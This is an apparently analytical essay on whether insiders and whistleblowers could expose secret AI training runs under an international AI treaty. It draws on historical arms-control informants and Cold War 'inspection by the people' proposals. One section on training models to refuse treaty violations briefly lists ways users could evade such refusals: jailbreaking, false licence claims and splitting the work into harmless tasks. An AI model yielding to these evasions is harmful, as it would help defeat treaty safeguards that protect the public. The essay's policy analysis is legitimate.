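In 2003 Iran delayed nuclear inspectors' access to a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric and renovated the building, but the International Atomic Energy Agency still found traces of enriched uranium there. An overwritten disk leaves no comparable trace, so a copy of the logs that the technician saved beforehand could be the best evidence in the case.

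Small clusters are easier to move. Seventeen H100s fit in three servers, which two people could remove by van before the Council finished its discussion. If the accused government sits on the Council, it may have much more than 24 hours' warning.

### Whether inspectors arrive in time

The table adds up the delays for a fast case and a slow one. The figures are illustrative, except for the 24 hours and the five days that the draft gives an accused country to answer a formal complaint.

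| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Insider decides to report | 1 day | 180 days |
| Insider waits for a safe chance | 1 day | 45 days |
| Agency checks the report | 3 days | 30 days |
| Accused country answers | Skipped | 5 days |
| Council decides | 1 day | 7 days |
| Inspectors get access | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 7 days | 268 days |

The 45 days are the average wait for an interview if interviews take place every three months. Six months of hesitation is not an especially pessimistic assumption, since up to a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied took more than a year to make their first report. Official action can also be slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but international inspectors did not see it until February 2003.

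On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 5,000 H100s can reach its limit for new models in a little over two days, so even in the fast case inspectors would arrive after the run had passed the limit. If the insider noticed the run on its first day, inspectors would arrive before it passed the limit only if the cluster had fewer than about 1,700 chips in the fast case, or fewer than about 44 in the slow case.

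This comparison is too pessimistic if somebody reports the data centre before training starts. Electricians and chip suppliers may know about a hidden data centre months before it is ready, and an undeclared cluster violates the draft even before anyone uses it for training. A treaty agency should therefore try especially hard to reach construction workers and suppliers, who are also likely to feel less loyal to the project than its researchers. Even a late report could stop the project's later training runs.

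### The chance that anybody reports

By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Meta credited 529 to Llama 3. Suppose a secret project has 200 insiders, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report within the year is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

If each insider's chance is only 0.1 percent, the result falls to about 18 percent. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often people report secret AI projects. But they show that many insiders, each unlikely to report, can together pose a serious risk to the violator.

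The calculation's weakest assumption is that the 200 people decide independently. Managers choose whom to hire, and may pick people who share their politics or their belief that a rival country is cheating. The staff may also live together on a guarded site, where each person's silence reassures the others. If so, their choices are closer to a single decision than to 200 separate ones.

| Assumption about the project | Chance of a report within a year |
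|---|---|
| 200 independent insiders at 0.5% each | 63% |
| 200 independent insiders at 0.1% each | 18% |
| Only 20 of the 200 understand what they are working on, at 0.5% each | 10% |
| 50% chance that everyone is loyal; otherwise 1% each | 43% |
| 90% chance that everyone is loyal; otherwise 5% each | 10% |

The average insider is exactly as likely to report in the last two rows as in the first. The chance of a report is lower because the willing informants are concentrated in a few projects, which generate more reports than necessary, while projects with loyal insiders generate none.

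Secrecy has a similar effect. If managers tell most of the staff that they are working on a licensed weather model, those people have nothing to report. As a countermeasure, Scher describes requiring organisations to submit regular statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. To sign honestly, each employee would have to find out what the others were doing. This would work for a declared company with a hidden programme, but not for an organisation that officially does not exist.

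Shared loyalty can also break down suddenly. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. The answers filled almost 700 pages. Scher cites the order as a precedent for leaders who want to show they take compliance seriously. The response to it also suggests that some insiders keep quiet only until someone in authority asks them to speak.

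### Fewer human insiders

AI systems are taking over some of the work that would otherwise create witnesses. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours.

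When an AI system leads a quarter of the research, its supervisors still know what it is doing, so the number of witnesses falls by less than a quarter. But if automation let a secret project shrink from 200 people to 20, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 63 percent to 10 percent. To restore the original figure, each remaining insider would have to be about ten times as likely to report, but a team of 20 is easier to fill with loyal people. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Those outside the research team may become the most important informants.

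Automation could also make declared organisations easier to monitor. Scher argues that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. Inspectors could read everything a company's AI agents wrote, which few people would accept for its employees. A secret project would not give inspectors that access, and it could copy an AI researcher far more easily than recruit a human one.

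### AI models that refuse to help

If AI systems do the work of human insiders, developers could train them to respond to treaty violations as some of those insiders would. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries agree to train their models to refuse to help violate international treaties. Baker and colleagues mention a more ambitious version, in which AI systems working as engineers would also try to report violations.

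The proposal would work best against a small group that used a commercial AI service. The company running the service controls the model, so the group could not retrain it, and the company could see suspicious requests. The group could still try to trick the model into helping (jailbreaking), claim to have a licence, or divide the project into tasks that looked harmless.

A government or a leading AI company would have its own models and could train the refusals out of them. A model on an isolated cluster would also have no way to contact an inspector. Baker and colleagues reply that whoever removed the refusals, or decided to leave them out, could become a whistleblower. That is true, but this work might add only one or two people to a team that its managers had already chosen for loyalty.

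It is also hard to check that another country has trained its models as promised. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the training, because existing tests cannot reliably show how a model is inclined to behave. They estimate that the proposal could take one to a hundred years, with a question mark after the hundred. They think it is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

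They still consider refusals worth pursuing because refusals could be cheap, which seems right. Automatic reporting is riskier. A model could mistake a licensed run for an illegal one, or a user could feed it false evidence. A model with millions of users could produce more false reports in a day than the agency could check in a year. It would be safer for a model to refuse and alert a person at the company that runs it. If that person ignored a credible alert, the company would have a human insider who knew about the violation.

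## When the government itself breaks the treaty

A government that breaks the treaty can train the refusals out of its AI models. It also employs the police and prosecutors, decides what counts as a secret, and may be able to veto an inspection. Scher and Thiergart plan mainly for this case. They assume that governments will play a major role in AI development and that attempts to evade verification will come from well-resourced states.

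### Prosecutors who work for the violator

Suppose an American president secretly orders the defence department to train a model far above the limit in the MIRI draft agreement. Even if a federal statute makes this a crime, the Attorney General can decline to prosecute, and the president can dismiss an Attorney General. If a later administration wants to bring charges, the engineers may already have presidential pardons. They could also argue that government lawyers had assured them the training was legal, which American courts sometimes accept as a defence.

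The president would probably be safe from prosecution too. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts.

Other countries give ministers similar control. Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act, prosecutors need the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the government, to charge anyone with making or using a chemical weapon. An AI statute could give this decision to an independent prosecutor, but the government could still withhold classified evidence.

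Foreign courts can do little while the leaders remain in office. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium had broken international law by issuing an arrest warrant for the Congo's serving foreign minister. Lower-ranking officials also have immunity abroad for most official acts, even after they leave their posts.

Officials' immunity has exceptions. In 1999 Britain's highest court held that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from charges of torture. One reason was that the Convention against Torture defines torture as something officials do or approve, so immunity for officials would have defeated its purpose. An AI treaty should state that its crimes cover officials and that their position is no defence. That could worry generals and engineers who expect the government to lose power in their lifetimes, though it would not get a serving president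 arrested.

### When a report becomes espionage

An engineer on a classified project commits a crime by describing it to anyone who lacks clearance, which would normally include a treaty inspector. Under the American Espionage Act, she can face up to ten years in prison. If she passes defence secrets to a foreign government, believing this will help it, the maximum is life imprisonment and in some cases death. Chinese law punishes giving state secrets to any foreign organisation, with similar maximum penalties. Because the MIRI draft requires its agency to share information with both Washington and Beijing, a prosecutor could argue that even a report to the agency helps a rival power.

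American rules forbid officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law. But these rules give the engineer no clear defence, and she would have to argue the point after her arrest.

### Carl von Ossietzky

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force after the First World War. In March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a Berlin weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by the aircraft designer Walter Kreiser. The article revealed that the army was secretly building an air force with help from the airline Lufthansa and a research institute. By then Germany had been violating the treaty for about eight years, since it began secret military cooperation with Soviet Russia in 1921.

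Prosecutors took two years to bring charges, partly because the foreign ministry feared that a trial would confirm the story. The court heard the case in secret in November 1931 and rejected all 19 defence witnesses. Government witnesses testified that the article was true and that its contents should have stayed secret. The judges held that a citizen owes loyalty to his country and may not denounce its treaty violations on his own initiative. They sentenced both men to 18 months in prison.

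Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before an amnesty freed him, but the Nazis arrested him in February 1933 and sent him to a concentration camp. He received the 1935 Nobel Peace Prize and died in 1938. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to reopen his case.

Foreign newspapers pointed out that the sentence was evidence of a secret air force, but foreign governments took no effective action. The Allied inspectors had left Germany in 1927, so no inspectorate could follow up the article. The violation continued because the countries that learned of it did not stop it, and better protection for informants would not have changed that.

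### Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then violated it on a large scale. Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian Soviet agency founded in 1974, eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and researched weapons that used anthrax, plague and other diseases.

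Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989, more than 14 years into the violation. He revealed that the programme was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-in-command, went to the United States in 1992, took the name Ken Alibek and confirmed the account. Both men lived safely in the West.

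The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev to avoid weakening him in public. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where the hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed that September to let the two countries visit more sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to either country.

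Biopreparat also allows a rough estimate of how often insiders report a closed state's violations. If it averaged 15,000 staff over its first 15 years, they worked 225,000 person-years before Pasechnik became the first senior scientist to defect. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 insiders would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of being reported within a year.

Most of the staff may not have known what the work was for. If only 1 in 100 understood it, the rate rises to one report per 2,250 person-years, and the chance that at least one of 200 insiders reports rises to about 8.5 percent. That is still well below the 63 percent that follows if each insider has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting. However, an estimate from a single defection could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

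### Vil Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the Soviet Union's most advanced nerve agents, the Novichok group. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had continued this work while promising to disarm. The programme, then about 20 years old, broke no treaty in force, because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until the following January. But Gorbachev had said in 1987 that the country no longer made chemical weapons.

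The security services arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets. He argued in part that the rules he had supposedly broken were secret, and Russia's 1993 constitution barred courts from applying unpublished rules. After a closed trial, two short periods in jail and protests from abroad, prosecutors dropped the charges in March 1994. He later moved to the United States.

Other governments did little with what he had revealed. Russia joined the Convention in 1997 without declaring any Novichok agents. In 2009, after Mirzayanov had published a book containing their chemical structures, the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing it. The Convention's members added the agents to its lists 27 years after Mirzayanov's article, and only after someone had used a Novichok against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018.

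| | Age of the programme when exposed | What happened to the informant | What other states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ossietzky, 1929 | About 8 years | Prison, later a concentration camp | Nothing effective |
| Pasechnik, 1989 | About 15 years | Safe in Britain | Private protests, then visits |
| Alibek, 1992 | About 18 years | Safe in the United States | More visits, which soon stopped |
| Mirzayanov, 1992 | About 20 years | Two short periods in jail | Little until 2018 |

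The two men who left their country before talking avoided punishment, while the two who published at home went to jail. Four famous cases cannot show how often people report violations, but in all four the violation was years old and other governments reacted weakly.

### Inspection by the people

Arms control researchers of the 1950s and 1960s hoped to get such reports much sooner by asking entire populations to help. *Psychological inspection* (1960), from the American research organisation RAND, proposed looking for violations "in people, not in places".

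Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, set out the best-known version, "inspection by the people", in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958). He wanted the treaty to require every citizen to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would explain on radio and television what to look for, protect those who came forward and help them move abroad. Citizens could report by ordinary post, and inspectors would constantly send themselves test letters from all over the country to check that the government was not intercepting the reports.

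Melman's argument depended on a secret arms programme needing many people. He estimated that a large missile took 400,000 hours of labour, or 200 person-years. An arsenal of 200 to 400 would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, and one defector could reveal it. A secret AI project with 200 staff would use only as much labour in a year as one of those missiles, so the argument is much weaker for AI, even before automation reduces the staff further.

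The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's plan for a stronger United Nations included a duty to report violations, rewards for informants, and asylum for them and their families. Lewis Bohn, an early advocate of the idea, wanted every country to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors.

In *On Disarmament*, the physicist Leo Szilard (1961) proposed that the American president should call it a patriotic duty to report hidden bombs and pay one million dollars (about $11 million today), tax-free, to anyone who revealed a major violation. The informant could take the money and their family abroad.

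Szilard worried that people would stop looking if they never found anything, so he suggested a game. Small committees would hide some real bombs and earn bonuses for as long as nobody found them. The government would describe each hiding place in a sealed envelope, mix these envelopes with blank ones and deposit them all with an international commission. Other countries could open a random sample to see how many bombs were still hidden. Searchers would be at least as likely to find an illegally hidden bomb as one hidden for the game.

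The same method could test an AI treaty. If a country hid 40 small clusters and citizens found 30 within a year, a real secret cluster of similar size and secrecy would have about a 75 percent chance of being found in that time. The test would also protect informants, because an engineer who reported a real cluster could honestly say she had assumed it was part of the test. But the test could overestimate the chance of discovery, because managers of a real secret project would choose more loyal staff and threaten them with worse penalties than losing a bonus.

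### What people said they would do

In March 1958, polling organisations in six countries surveyed about 3,600 people for Melman's study, asking whether they would support such a system. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, designed the survey.

| Country | Favour international inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 73% | 80% |
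| Britain | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan expected support to fall with each question as the commitment became more personal. In the United States it rose, and many Americans explained that a citizen should obey the law. Such people might report violations if the law required it, even if they had doubts about the treaty.

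Among scientists and engineers, who would be the most likely to recognise a violation, 84 percent were willing to report, compared with 69 percent of others. But there were only 51 of them across all six countries. If most were American, nationality could explain much of the difference.

The question was also seriously flawed because it asked what people would do if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly making forbidden weapons. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, notes that many may not have realised this could mean their own government. This matters because reporting the army is far harder than reporting a criminal gang. Portnoy also cites a 1964 survey in Norway in which an overwhelming majority said they would cooperate, but Norwegians had little reason to suspect their government of building nuclear weapons.

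Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people would do under threat. Melman thought the system would still work if only half as many people acted as said they would. But at most about half of the American federal employees who witnessed wrongdoing reported it, and few of them risked a charge of treason. A survey of AI engineers that named their own government as the violator would be inexpensive and more useful.

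### From a moral duty to a treaty right

Interest faded later in the 1960s as the Cold War intensified and reconnaissance satellites gave governments another way to check on each other (Bansak 2012). The end of the Cold War revived it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, argued in *Societal Verification* (1993) that physical inspection might be 90 to 95 percent effective. He considered that enough for most weapons but not for a treaty abolishing nuclear ones, and he wanted national laws to make reporting both a right and a duty.

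He also wanted scientists to keep a register of their colleagues and note who changed jobs, stopped publishing or recruited more young researchers than a project seemed to need. This can work, as it did in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the United States was probably building a bomb. A similar register of AI researchers could help inspectors find a secret project even if nobody inside it talked. But companies already leave so much of their work unpublished that a researcher who stops publishing is weaker evidence than in 1942.

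The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted to the United Nations in 2007, turns these ideas into treaty clauses. Lawyers, scientists and disarmament campaigners wrote it, and governments have never adopted it. Article VII requires people to report any violation to an international agency, and gives this duty priority over national security laws and employment contracts. No country may arrest, prosecute or try them for reporting. If a national court or official rules against someone because of a report, that person can appeal to the agency, whose decision is final. Every other member must offer asylum to an informant who is in danger at home.

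The agency can also exempt violators from punishment if they confess before it learns of the violation from anyone else. It must consider how serious the violation was and whether the confession makes it possible to reverse the consequences. Under an AI treaty, such an exemption could persuade an engineer to confess while inspectors can still delete the model. A clause on cash rewards is in square brackets because the drafters had not settled it.

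The clause that overrides secrecy law is probably the most valuable of these, but like any other treaty promise, it needs national legislation. If a country has passed that legislation, an engineer charged with espionage can ask a judge to dismiss the case, and an independent judge has grounds to do so. If it hasn't, or if its judges take orders, the clause only gives foreign governments a reason to protest.

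### Loyalty, danger and spying

Many people would refuse to report their own country to foreigners. Rotblat replied that the threat of human extinction calls for a wider loyalty to mankind, which would take years of education to develop. Szilard's approach requires less of people, because reporting becomes patriotic when their president tells them that hidden bombs endanger the country. This works only while the government publicly supports the treaty. Szilard himself doubted that Soviet citizens would believe that officials had hidden bombs against the government's orders.

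Portnoy thought that people will mostly do nothing when their government contradicts the law. He saw popular support for the treaty as the best remedy, and cited a study of interwar treaties that found more violations of treaties imposed by victors than of freely negotiated ones. That may help to explain Ossietzky's treatment, since most Germans hated the Treaty of Versailles. But the Soviet Union freely negotiated the ban on biological weapons and still broke it.

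Informants also fear for their families. The MIRI draft offers asylum to relatives as well, but asylum cannot help people whose government will not let them leave. Pasechnik could defect because he was able to travel for work. A treaty could therefore guarantee researchers the right to attend conferences abroad with their families, and treat a sudden travel ban on a group of leading engineers as grounds for an inspection.

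Melman accepted that the method would probably achieve little in the Soviet Union, where people could not safely criticise the government. Rotblat was more hopeful because he thought that even in a dictatorship a handful of reports would be enough to start an investigation. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he was ready to sign a proposal to make the whole population inspectors. He risked nothing by saying so, and what happened at Biopreparat supports Melman's view.

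This creates an imbalance, since citizens of an open country would expose its violations more often than citizens of a closed country would. Szilard thought each power could use different means to convince the others that it was not cheating. A closed country could make up for its citizens' silence by accepting more physical inspections.

Governments would also suspect that the system was a cover for spying. A foreign intelligence service could recruit engineers under the pretence of enforcing the treaty, then ask them about missiles. Portnoy's proposal makes this suspicion worse, because it would send each report to the rival power, which would compare it with its own intelligence.

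As a partial remedy, Szilard suggested that plain-clothes inspectors working for foreign governments register secretly with the international commission, which would name a few at random each year so that the host country's police could check what they were doing. An AI treaty could apply a similar check to officials who receive reports. It could also protect only disclosures about AI chips, training runs and banned research, so that an engineer who handed over missile designs would still be treated as a spy.

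The United States and China would still have their own intelligence services, and Scher and colleagues intend the MIRI draft to support independent verification by both countries. A Chinese engineer who did not trust the treaty's agency could therefore contact American officials, as Pasechnik contacted the British. This channel is useful because her government cannot close it, but it is also the one most likely to lead to a treason charge.

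### Deterrence through uncertainty

A government planning a secret project cannot know which of its engineers might talk. Becker's condition for deterring companies applies to it too. If exposure would cost the government its gain G and a further loss L, a chance of exposure d deters it when

d > G / (G + L)

A 33 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter a government if the further loss would be twice what the project is worth, but the chance has to exceed 91 percent if that loss would be only a tenth of the project's worth. Weimar Germany, the Soviet Union and Russia all suffered little when informants exposed them, so even a fairly high risk of exposure might not have deterred them.

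Szilard relied on the threat that the other powers would leave the treaty. That would be a heavy loss for a country that valued the treaty, but the threat might not be believable for AI. If the United States thinks an unrestricted race would probably end in human extinction, it will hesitate to restart one over a single model that China trained illegally. A smaller penalty that governments agree on in advance, such as giving up a fixed number of chips for each confirmed violation, would be easier to believe.
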